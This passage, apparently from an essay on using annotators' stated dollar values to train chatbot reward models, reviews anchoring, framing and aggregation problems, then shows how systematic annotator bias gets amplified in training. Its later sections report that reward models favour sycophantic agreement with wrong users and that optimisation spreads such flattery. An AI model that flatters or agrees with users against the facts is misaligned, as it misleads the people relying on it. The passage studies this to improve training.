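A more basic worry is that people may have no particular amount in mind, and so start from whatever number is at hand, which psychologists call an anchor. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed six products to 55 business students and asked whether they would buy each for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. They had good reason to be honest, because a random draw could turn one of their answers into a real purchase.

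Students with high numbers offered far more. These are the averages for the lowest and highest fifths of the class:

| Product | Lowest numbers | Highest numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar majority valued the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness" because the level of the valuations is arbitrary, but people keep their later answers consistent with the first.

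The items kept their order, but the dollar differences between them changed. The keyboard was worth $7.45 more than the trackball to students with the lowest numbers and $29.46 more to those with the highest. The ratios changed much less. The keyboard was worth 1.9 times as much as the trackball in one group and 2.1 times in the other, and for the wines the ratio was about 1.35 in both. The anchor seems to have multiplied all of a student's amounts by roughly the same factor, and a developer could undo most of that by dividing each annotator's amounts by their spread, as Whitfill and Slocum do.

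That correction works only because each student had one anchor for all six products. If the anchor changes from item to item, because the slider starts in a different position or the annotator has just valued a trivial improvement, no single factor will correct all of the annotator's answers.

Ariely and colleagues also tried the method on something with no market price. They played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, most of them students, and asked some if they would hear it again for 10 cents and others if they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for tones of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, over nine rounds. The average was 40 cents after the 10-cent anchor, 60 cents after the 50-cent anchor and 44 cents with no anchor. Participants had already heard the tone when they named their prices, so unfamiliarity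 with it can't explain the gap.

### How the anchoring result has held up

Later teams mostly found weaker anchoring effects on prices, and in 2012 Drew Fudenberg and colleagues found no significant effect. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) contrasts this mixed record with the robust results for factual guesses, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations.

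*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies of how anchors affect buying and selling prices, and found a moderate overall effect, smaller than early studies had reported. Anchors had less influence when they were random, when people were setting a selling price, or when the anchor didn't suit the thing being valued. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a wider meta-analysis, found a large effect even after correcting for unpublished null results. It also found that random anchors have less influence, but its results suggest that incentives do reduce the effect.

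The numbers annotators see, such as amounts in a worked example, the top of a payment scale or a colleague's answer, are rarely random. Annotators can reasonably take them as hints about what the developer expects. The pooled results suggest that such hints would shift their answers more than random numbers, such as the digits of a social security number, would.

### Whether people pay more for more

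Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds so that migrating birds wouldn't drown in them. Some read that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If those sums measured the value of birds, each bird would be worth about 90 times as much in the first group as in the last.

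Critics of the survey note that it also described the three numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, so a reader who went by the percentages would see little difference. Each person also saw only one number, with nothing to compare it with. Ariely and colleagues mention an experiment in which people judged two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. The first did better when the candidates were judged separately, but people preferred the second when they saw both side by side, because they could then see how much larger 5,000 was.

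CardinalPrefs annotators see two answers together, so they should notice that one is better, but they don't see two questions together. An annotator who would pay $5 for a correction that spares one user a wasted trip might also pay $5 for one that prevents a death, if the two items come up an hour apart. This would compress the largest differences, which are the ones utilities are supposed to preserve. Always showing a few reference items beside the current one would probably help more than describing the current one better.

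### Money that nobody has to pay

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) pooled 28 studies that compared stated amounts with real payments and found a median ratio of stated to real amounts of 1.35. The average was about 2.6 because a few studies found very large overstatements. For ordinary consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) found that people overstated by about 21%. They also found that asking people directly for an amount worked better than inferring it from hypothetical choices, which gives some support to Whitfill and Slocum's approach.

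An exaggeration of 35% on every item would be harmless. But the gap between that median and that average suggests that the factor varies a lot between cases. Annotators may exaggerate more when an answer involves something they feel they ought to care about. If they state $6 for a safety warning worth $3 to them, and $2 for a clearer table worth $2 to them, training will overweight the warning by a factor of two.

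The value people state also depends on whether they are selling or buying. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while people without one would pay only $2.87. A third group, who had no mug and chose between a mug and cash, valued it at $3.12, so most of the gap comes from having something to lose. An annotator comparing two chatbot answers owns neither and is closest to the third group. The effect is therefore probably small as long as the instructions don't treat the better answer as something the user already has.

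### Can a good survey avoid all this?

After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, economists disagreed about whether courts should count what the public said in such surveys it would pay to prevent another spill. In 1993 a panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that careful surveys could be reliable enough to serve as a starting point for assessing damages. The panel recommended in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote on a stated price, reminders of what else the money could buy, and a check that people would pay more to prevent more damage.

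Richard Carson, who has designed many of these surveys, argued in 2012 that well-run ones usually pass that check, and that people answer more carefully if they believe the result will affect a real decision. Jerry Hausman replied in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* that people in these surveys still exaggerate what they would pay, give different prices for buying and selling, and respond too little to quantity. He thinks the panel's check is too easy, because a survey passes even if people will pay only slightly more for a hundred times as many birds. He would also require the amounts for separate parts to add up to the amount for the whole.

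Hausman's stricter test is more useful to AI developers because a reward model uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. The panel's yes-or-no format also has a drawback, because the stated price is itself an anchor. In surveys about public goods, a higher price in the opening question led people to name higher amounts afterwards (Ariely and colleagues cite two such surveys).

Carson's point about real decisions gives some reason for optimism. Annotators don't pay the amounts they state, but their answers do have consequences, since they may influence what a chatbot later says to millions of people. A developer could tell annotators about these consequences.

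### What should carry over to chatbot answers

Low stakes and the absence of payment mostly affect how large the stated amounts are, and rescaling can correct much of that. The effect of framing is harder to remove, because the wording is part of the answer that the annotator is judging. Two replies about the swollen calf might give the same facts, one saying that four in five such cases are harmless and the other that one in five is a blood clot. An annotator who states a higher amount for the reassuring version may value its kindness, which the developer wants to know, or may have been led by the wording to think the danger is lower, which the developer doesn't want to reward.

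Experiments with AI answers show similar confusion. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji found that answers with deliberate factual errors scored better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A utility can't correct for an error that the annotator never noticed. Asking for an amount might make matters worse, because annotators could assign a large sum to a confidently worded mistake.

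The answers' position on the screen seems to matter less, at least for simple judgements, since swapping the two answers barely changed the similarity ratings from Qiu and colleagues' annotators. But rating similarity doesn't involve choosing the better answer, so that test couldn't reveal a habit of favouring the answer on the left.

When annotators value many items, each judgement can anchor the next. An annotator who has just put $8 on a missed emergency may value a clearer table at $1, but at $3 after a run of spelling corrections. Shuffling the items separately for each annotator prevents everyone from making the same error on the same item, but it doesn't make any single amount more accurate.

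### Tired and distressed annotators

Long sessions may change what annotators like as well as how carefully they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained strain, for instance after hours of prompts about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They propose how to look for this effect but do not measure it. They cite evidence of strain mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and acknowledge having little evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

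Their calculation shows why the possibility deserves a test. Let $p_0$ be the usual probability that annotators prefer the more comforting answer, $f$ the share of judgements made under strain, and $\delta$ the change that strain causes. The recorded preference is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If strain affects 20% of judgements and adds 15 percentage points to one answer's chance of being preferred, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The fitted utility gap is only 0.12, but it recurs on every prompt of that kind, and collecting more judgements under the same conditions won't shrink it.

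Shared conditions also make the shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula for clustered data, the 1,000 annotators then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured that correlation for chatbot annotators.

Under the framework, researchers would compare annotators' preferences with indirect signs of strain, such as session length and the recent share of disturbing prompts. If preferences stayed stable as these signs varied, after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that strain shifts preferences. Testing the most direct prediction, that annotators favor unconditional comfort more as their exposure to disturbing prompts grows, requires records that only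 AI companies hold.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore plan a pilot that checks whether publicly available models respond with extra warmth to prompts about distress but not to neutral ones. This seems a weak test of the cause, because a company might have trained its model to do this on purpose, an alternative explanation they list. A company could learn more by giving randomly chosen annotators a break or a change of topic, then repeating a few items.

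### Remedies, and how much they helped

The most impressive result came from rewriting the numbers, which cut the gap between the survival and mortality wordings from 42 percentage points to 2 in Macchi and Zulato's second experiment. A developer could write every risk in one such format for annotators who judge outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman observe that choices would agree if people translated both versions into a common form, but that people don't do this unprompted.

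Showing people both wordings at once does not reliably remove the framing effect. Woodhead describes an experiment by Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein in which seeing two versions of a drug choice reduced the effect. But *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* describes a study in which people who read both the positive and the negative figures rated a more toxic but more effective treatment about the same as people who had read only the positive ones.

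Asking people for reasons before they choose has countered framing effects in several experiments that Woodhead reviews. Miller and Fagley (1991) removed the effect this way. Sieck and Yates (1997) removed it on one problem but not on another, and merely telling people that they would have to explain their choices later didn't help. In Woodhead's own test, a questionnaire designed to counter framing left no significant effect among younger adults, but older adults who filled it in still showed one. Writing reasons takes time, so it would suit a developer who wants careful values for fifty outcomes much better than one who wants quick amounts for 25,000 pairs.

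Starting each slider at a random position spreads the error from anchors across answers but doesn't remove it. In the experiment with the unpleasant tone, if half of the listeners had seen the low anchor and half the high one, their average would have been about 50 cents, 6 cents above the average of those who had seen no anchor. A blank box, or a slider with no marker until the annotator clicks, looks safer.

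Follow-up questions didn't remove the anchor either. After giving each price, listeners in Ariely and colleagues' experiment said whether they would accept 5 cents less or 5 cents more, and had to give a new answer if their replies conflicted. This check catches slips, but it can't detect an arbitrary price when the listener's replies are consistent with it.

The Indonesian health interviews provide some evidence that practice items help. The interviews improved after a retraining, but the retraining also introduced a longer practice example, so the effect of the example alone is unclear. In a task about money, every practice item also includes an amount that can anchor later answers. A developer could test for this by giving annotators different example amounts and checking whether their later answers shift toward them.

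A developer can test for wording effects in the same way, by showing half of the annotators one description of an outcome and the other half a different description of the same outcome. About 46 people in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one Tversky and Kahneman report.

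## Whether utilities can be compared across annotators and questions

An annotator's utilities can be careful and consistent from week to week and still distort a reward model, because the model is trained on many annotators and questions together. Training gives a 10-point gap the same weight wherever it occurs. If one annotator deducts 10 points for a missed blood clot and another deducts 10 for a clumsy sentence, the trained chatbot will treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

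### A shifted zero and a stretched unit

Suppose a developer can release chatbot A or chatbot B. On the swollen calf, annotators score A's answer 60 and B's 40. On the cover letter, they score A's answer 50 and B's 65. The totals then depend on the scale that annotators use for the letter:

| Scores for the letter | A's total | B's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As given | 110 | 105 |
| 30 points added to both answers | 140 | 135 |
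| Both answers' scores doubled | 160 | 170 |

Adding 30 points leaves A ahead by 5, as before. Doubling the scores turns B's lead on the letter from 15 points into 30, and B wins overall. A generous annotator therefore does no harm if she is equally generous to every answer to a question. (If she scores only A's letter and a stricter colleague scores only B's, her generosity no longer cancels out.)

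Rating instructions can easily make a point represent different amounts of utility on different questions. If 0 means the worst imaginable answer to the question and 100 the best, a question on which someone's life depends has the same 100-point range as a question about a comma.

Instructions alone can't make utilities comparable between people. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, so no set of choices can show that her unit is larger or smaller than someone else's. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, but his proof doesn't supply the weights. Health economists usually set death to 0 and full health to 1 for everybody. This convention is a moral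 decision to count people equally, which no interview could confirm or refute.

### What dividing by the standard deviation erases

Whitfill and Slocum rescale each annotator's amounts by the spread of those amounts. This removes the effect of an annotator simply naming larger sums, but it can also remove real differences in how much people have at stake.

Suppose Nadia, who takes a blood thinner, and Tom, who takes no medicines, each put a dollar value on five possible changes to a chatbot. One change adds a warning about painkillers that can cause bleeding. Nadia would pay $20 for it. Tom finds such warnings tiresome and would pay $1 to avoid it. Neither would pay anything for the other four changes.

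| | Nadia | Tom | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount for the warning | $20 | −$1 | $19 |
| Standard deviation of the five amounts | $8 | $0.40 | |
| Amount divided by standard deviation | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

The warning is clearly worth adding before the division, but afterwards Tom's irritation exactly cancels Nadia's risk of a bleed, and one more annotator like Tom would get the warning dropped.

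The division would have been right if Tom cared as much as Nadia but named small sums because he was short of money or because his practice example used small sums. The ten amounts would look the same whether he cared less or just as much, so a developer needs other information. The developer could ask both annotators to value the warning on behalf of the same described user, say a 60-year-old on blood thinners. Their own circumstances should then matter less, and any remaining difference in spread is more likely to come from how they use numbers.

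Dividing by the spread can also erase differences between questions. If one annotator gets medical emergencies and states $10, $20 and $30, while another gets recipes and states $1, $2 and $3, the rescaled amounts are identical. Assigning questions at random mostly prevents this if each annotator gets enough of them.

### Psychiatrists' ratings in MENTAT

These problems arose with careful experts in MENTAT, a dataset of psychiatric questions from Lamparth and colleagues. Eight clinicians rated the validity of each option on a slider. The options were in random order, the sliders started at random positions, and the clinicians had to touch every slider before going on.

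The 57 ambiguous questions received 657 sets of ratings, an average of 11.5 per question. There were only eight clinicians, so at least 201 of those sets must come from someone who had already rated the same question, sometimes with a different gender for the patient. These repeats could show how closely each clinician agrees with their own earlier ratings. Agreement between clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from slightly below 0 to 0.8 depending on the question, where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Lamparth and colleagues kept the questions with low agreement because they wanted cases on which experts differ.

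After reducing the ratings to comparisons, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model with two extra numbers for each clinician $a$:

$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)\right)}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the shared score of option $i$, $\alpha_a$ is the clinician's slope and $\gamma_a$ is the offset. The slope measures how reliably the clinician's order follows the shared scores. If two options' scores differ by 1 and the offset is zero, a clinician with a slope of 0.5 puts the higher-scoring option first 62% of the time, and one with a slope of 2 does so 88% of the time. The fitting kept slopes between 0.5 and 2 and penalised those far from 1. It kept offsets between −3 and 3 and penalised those far from 0. The published preferences use only the shared scores.

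The slope can't correct for people who spread their ratings widely, because the comparisons don record how much better one option is than the other. A clinician who always separates options by one point can have the same slope as a colleague who always separates them by fifty. The slope does affect how much each clinician's opinion counts. When two options are nearly tied, a judgement from a clinician with a slope of 2 carries 16 times as much information about the shared scores as one from a clinician with a slope of 0.5. Someone with steady but unusual views would get a low slope, and so less influence.

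The offset is harder to interpret. With an offset of 1 and two equally good options, the formula gives whichever option is listed first a 73% chance of beating the other, so the offset's meaning depends on the order of options in each pair. All eight offsets were positive, which Lamparth and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians tend to pick one favourite over all the rest. But the offsets would also be positive if the software listed the winner first.

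The slopes and offsets do seem to help. The model that includes them always ranks the option the question's writer thought best among the top three, but the plain Bradley–Terry model ranks it last for some questions. The researchers admit this isn't an ideal test, and some of the question writers were also annotators.

Reducing scores to comparisons discards how strongly each annotator prefers one option, and no slope can restore that information. Suppose two clinicians rate admission to hospital 55 and discharge 50, while a third, who has noticed something dangerous about admission, rates them 5 and 95. Admission wins two of the three comparisons, but its average score is 38, while discharge averages 65.

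The reduction also gives each question a different unit. In a Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two options grows with agreement. If 95% of comparisons favour one billing code over another, the gap is 2.9, and if 60% favour admitting a suicidal patient, the gap is 0.4. A developer who used these gaps as rewards would treat the choice of billing code as about seven times as important as the decision to admit the patient. Lamparth and colleagues built MENTAT for testing models, where this matters much less, and they published the raw scores so that others can recover the sizes.

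Even the raw scores aren't utilities. A wrong billing code and a decision to send home a man who had just threatened to jump from a roof could both rightly get a validity of 0, though only the second could lead to a death. Some of the questions also ask how "most psychiatrists" would triage the case, so a clinician who answers literally is predicting what colleagues would do. After fitting the model, the researchers asked one expert to mark the objectively wrong options, and they set the probability of each to zero regardless of how much harm it would do.

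### Patients, professionals and laypeople

All eight MENTAT annotators were doctors. Bijlenga and colleagues show that valuations can change when the people who live with an outcome value it too. They asked 24 women who had recently had a complicated pregnancy, 30 gynaecologists, midwives and trainees, and 27 laypeople. Everyone valued the same descriptions, which covered the mother's health before the birth, the wait for delivery, the type of delivery, and how mother and baby fared afterwards. In the time trade-off, participants said how much of the mother's healthy life, up to ten years, they would give up to make mother and baby fully healthy.

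The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in values came from each source:

| Source of variation | Rating scale | Time trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The baby's outcome | 52.9% | 47.5% |
| The mother's outcome | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Groups differ in their average level | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| Groups differ in the weight they give the baby's outcome | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| People within a group differ | 8.1% | 4.8% |
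| Unexplained | 17.2% | 32.9% |

(The table leaves out some small sources, and the published time trade-off figures add up to 102%.)

The respondent's group accounts for 6.8% of the variation in ratings and 14.8% of the variation in trade-offs. The paper reports 15.0% and 19.6%, but those figures include differences between people within a group.

The kind of difference between groups matters more than its size. On the rating scale, the groups differed mainly in their average level, which is harmless if the same people value every answer to a question. In the time trade-off, they differed almost entirely in how much a bad outcome for the baby lowered the utility. That changes the gaps between utilities, so a developer who pooled the groups would get a different reward model depending on how many people it had recruited from each.

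Which group seems to care most about the worst outcome depends on the method. Compared with a healthy baby, a baby's death lowered the rating by 0.29 among patients, 0.31 among professionals and 0.37 among laypeople. In the time trade-off, the drop was largest among patients, at 0.69, and was 0.62 in both other groups. The groups are small and these gaps may be due to chance, but anyone who wanted to give extra weight to the people who care most would first have to choose a method.

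The study also shows how little a person's consistency has to do with agreement between people. For the time trade-off, the intraclass correlations were:

| Group | Same person, asked twice | Different people in the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Professionals | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Laypeople | 0.51 | 0.33 |

Patients gave steady answers but disagreed with each other, so a developer who only retested each of them would miss the disagreement. The professionals appear to agree with their colleagues more than with themselves, which is probably a quirk of the measure. The retest covered only four descriptions, and Bijlenga and colleagues note that professionals used a narrow range of values, so small changes lowered their correlation a lot. (The paper's abstract calls retest reliability equal across groups, which is hard to square with a range from 0.24 to 0.74.)

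Patients and laypeople didn't agree more when asked for choices instead of numbers. Both groups' answers were used to rank the features of a pregnancy by importance, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for the rating scale, 0.46 for the time trade-off and 0.12 for choices. Each person made only about twenty choices, so much of that last figure may be due to noise.

Shared reference items offer a partial remedy. Everyone rated the best and worst possible descriptions, and the distance between the two ratings was 0.87 for patients, 0.83 for laypeople and 0.80 for professionals. A developer could rescale each group's ratings so that these distances match. This correction is smaller and more defensible than dividing by standard deviations, since the items are the same for everyone. But it assumes that the difference between the worst pregnancy and the best matters equally to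 all three groups, which might not be true of women who had recently been through a bad one.

### Three reasons to listen to an annotator

Whether a developer should correct such differences depends on why it is asking annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators.

Annotators can act as an extension of the developer, judging as the developer would if it had the time. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, and counted it against candidate annotators if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Annotators can instead serve as evidence, because they know something the developer doesn't, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can serve as authorities, a representative sample of the public with a right to settle the question, in which case the developer has reason to comply even when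 it thinks they are wrong.

The first three columns below follow Coyne. The last column extends the argument to utilities, which the paper doesn't discuss.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check their answers | What to do if one person's numbers spread more widely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | People who judge as the developer does | Compare with the developer's own answers | Rescale to match the developer |
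| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Compare annotators with each other | Rescale if the facts don't explain it |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Find out whether the stakes differ before rescaling |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't demand agreement | Choose a rule on grounds of fairness |

Whitfill and Slocum want to recover the developer's preferences, so their annotators are extensions of the developer. Nadia's blood thinner would be irrelevant in that role unless the developer cares about users like her. In that case, Tom should have valued the warning highly too. If Nadia and Tom are authorities, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to giving each person an equal say. That is a respectable political principle, but a developer that adopts it should be able to defend it on political grounds.

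Mixing annotators' roles can defeat the purpose of collecting their judgements. Removing inconsistent annotators may suit a developer who wants them to apply its own judgement, but in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues filtered, it would have removed the more permissive half of the public. Coyne also warns of companies that present their annotators as independent while overruling or dismissing those who disagree, which shifts the blame for harmful answers while the company keeps control. Vague instructions also confuse the roles, because an annotator told only to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, public opinion or her own view. Some of the disagreement in existing datasets may come from annotators resolving this in different ways.

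Coyne recommends splitting annotation into parts and choosing a role for each. For the calf question, doctors or clinical data should supply the chance of a clot, since that is a matter of evidence. The developer can decide how friendly the chatbot sounds. Patients or a representative public should judge how bad a wasted evening is compared with an untreated clot. The parts still have to be combined into one reward, so somebody has to decide how much friendliness is worth a percentage point of risk. Coyne accepts that this is unresolved and suggests treating the weights as another part that needs its own choice of role.

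Developers also decide whose preferences count when they decide whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) considers a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and lets a language model guess the rest. "Utility" in the paper means the accuracy of a person's labels, not the quality of an answer, but combining utilities across people raises a similar problem. The paper proves that maximising average accuracy can leave one group badly served even when the budget would have covered everyone's minimum needs. Its alternative gives more weight to people whose preferences the model guesses badly. At the setting tested, a small improvement for someone with an accuracy of 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9, and an extra weight doubles the priority of any group the developer names. With human labels for a fifth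 of the comparisons, the method achieved 75–86% of the improvement in predicting preferences that true labels for every comparison would have given. The people in that training experiment were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work with a real public.

### Communities, physicians and models

Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School wants much better data on whose values medical AI follows. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) starts from triage, where AI already helps decide which patients come first. It proposes an international effort to record how laypeople and professionals make such decisions and how they think the decisions should be made. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025), the plan is to test language models against the decisions of communities in places such as rural India and Chinese and American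 cities, and to see whether developers can adjust the models to local values. Asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, Kohane said that models can and should reflect such differences.

The project would collect decisions instead of utilities. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier study of triage, likewise uses pairwise choices and tries to assume as little as possible about anyone's utilities. Collecting decisions avoids asking people for numbers they may not have. The decisions can show that a village and a city would send different patients in first, but without further assumptions they can't show how much either would lose by following the other's rule, which a developer training one model for both would need to know.

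*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), an audit that Kohane co-wrote, tries to infer from decisions how much weight the decision-maker gives to four principles: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The audit gave 50 clinical dilemmas to a panel of American physicians and to 12 language models. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable recommendations, tagged with the principles that favour them. A statistical model then uses the choices to estimate the weights for each physician or AI model.

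Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6–13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The models were very consistent, even on dilemmas that split the physicians. In tests of three models, running the same cases again changed about 3% of decisions, rewording the cases changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the values in them changed 23%.

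The percentages depend heavily on the tags. When physicians retagged the cases without seeing the original tags, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle and only 2 kept the same order of all four. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. So the claim that some models are unlike these doctors is fairly well supported, but the "44% autonomy" figure is too unreliable to base a reward on. The doctors were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and OpenAI paid for part of the research.

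The physicians also disagreed with each other about as much as the models did, so matching their average is a doubtful target. Chandak and colleagues are most concerned about a hospital adopting a single model. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can find another doctor, but a consistent model applies the same priorities to everyone. Nobody served on the panel as a patient, and the obstetric study suggests that patients might have weighed some outcomes differently.

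Kohane also led a proposal for labels that would show the values built into a medical AI tool. One tool may put saving money first while another favours autonomy or aggressive treatment, as the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* explains. Basu (2026) points out in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that nobody had the data to fill in such labels, and studies how models respond when patients state their own values.

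This could avoid much of the comparison problem when a decision affects only the person asking. If the woman with the swollen calf tells the chatbot how much she would mind a wasted evening, the chatbot can weigh that against her fear of a clot, and nobody has to put her utilities on the same scale as Nadia's or Tom's. But the chatbot would have to act on what she says, and Chandak and colleagues judge from earlier research that models are still hard to steer away from their default values.

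## What errors in utilities do to a reward model

Some errors in annotators' utilities are random, as when an annotator states a value slightly too high for one pair of answers and slightly too low for the next. Others are systematic and go in the same direction whenever an answer has a certain feature, such as a reassuring tone. With enough data, the random errors mostly cancel out in the reward model, but the systematic ones stay in its scores as if they were part of what people want. Training the chatbot can then increase their effect.

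### More data removes noise but not bias

The amount an annotator states for a better answer has three parts:

$$w = d + b + e$$

Here $d$ is the true difference in value, $b$ is the bias and $e$ is a random error that averages zero. Squared-error fitting pulls the gap between the two scores towards the average amount for pairs of that kind, which is $d+b$. After $n$ independent judgements of similar pairs, the expected squared error in the gap is

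$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random errors. Suppose annotators overvalue reassuring answers by 50 cents, and their random errors have a standard deviation of $3.

| Judgements of similar pairs | Typical random error left | Bias left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| 36 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 900 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 90,000 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

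After 36 judgements the two errors are equally large, and from then on the developer mostly pays to measure the wrong amount more precisely.

The guarantee that Whitfill and Slocum prove for unlimited data would still hold if the errors were random and averaged zero. With the bias, their method would instead return the chatbot that is best for someone who really would pay 50 cents for reassurance.

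Random errors can become systematic at the end of a scale. If an outcome is worth 0.98 and annotators' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the high errors get cut off because nobody can answer above 1, and the average answer falls to about 0.968. The harm then looks about 60% larger than it is (0.032 instead of 0.02). Squared error also gives a lot of weight to extreme answers. If nine annotators state $6 and a tenth types $60 by mistake, the average is $11.40. A developer could use the median, but that would also ignore a tenth annotator who really had ten times as much at stake.

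Averaging several reward models has the same limit. A 2026 statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes averaging as a practical way to reduce errors specific to individual models. But models trained on the same amounts all learn the annotators' shared bias.

### How training enlarges a small bias

The idealised training described earlier multiplies an answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, so a fixed error in the reward $r$ has more effect the more strongly training optimises for reward (larger $\beta$). Suppose a fifth of the original chatbot's answers are reassuring, and the reward model scores these half a point too high although they are no better or worse than the rest.

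| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Odds of a reassuring answer multiply by | Share of reassuring answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 10 | 148 | 97% |

Even the gap of 0.12 that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculated for annotators under strain would multiply the odds by 3.3 at $\beta = 10$.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a feature more common exactly when the original chatbot's answers with that feature have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than its answers without it. They apply this general rule to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Their proof that biased comparisons produce a biased reward assumes unlimited data, so a shortage of data can't explain the bias.

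They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a first reply. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the questions. They then generated $N$ answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ produced more agreement on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others. These reward models had learned from comparisons, but the rule depends only on the rewards, so a bias in stated amounts should have the same effect.

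A reward can be mostly right and still make answers worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into true quality $q$ and an irrelevant feature $s$ that annotators happened to favour:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Let $\alpha = 0.8$. A sound, plain answer with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0$ gets a reward of 0.72. A weaker, flattering answer with $q = 0.7$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.76, so training favours the weaker answer.

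Correcting a known bias can introduce other errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that training greatly amplifies a slight preference for long answers in the data, and that correcting for length can cause training to favor other features instead, most likely sycophancy or a confident tone. Two methods of correcting for length also more than doubled the failures on questions where annotators wanted the longer answer. Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and it doesn't remove the sycophancy the chatbot started with.

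Random error limits training too, because a search for the highest score tends to find answers that the reward model overrates by accident. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives how much true reward a developer can gain from $M$ comparisons if training may move the chatbot a distance $K$ from its original behaviour. The gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

Optimizing further than the data support therefore gains nothing and may do harm. By this formula, even a hundredfold increase in data, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises the possible gain by only about a quarter. The researchers checked the pattern with reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons from a much larger model. It persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The errors were independent, so the experiment doesn't show what a bias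 shared by all the labels would do.

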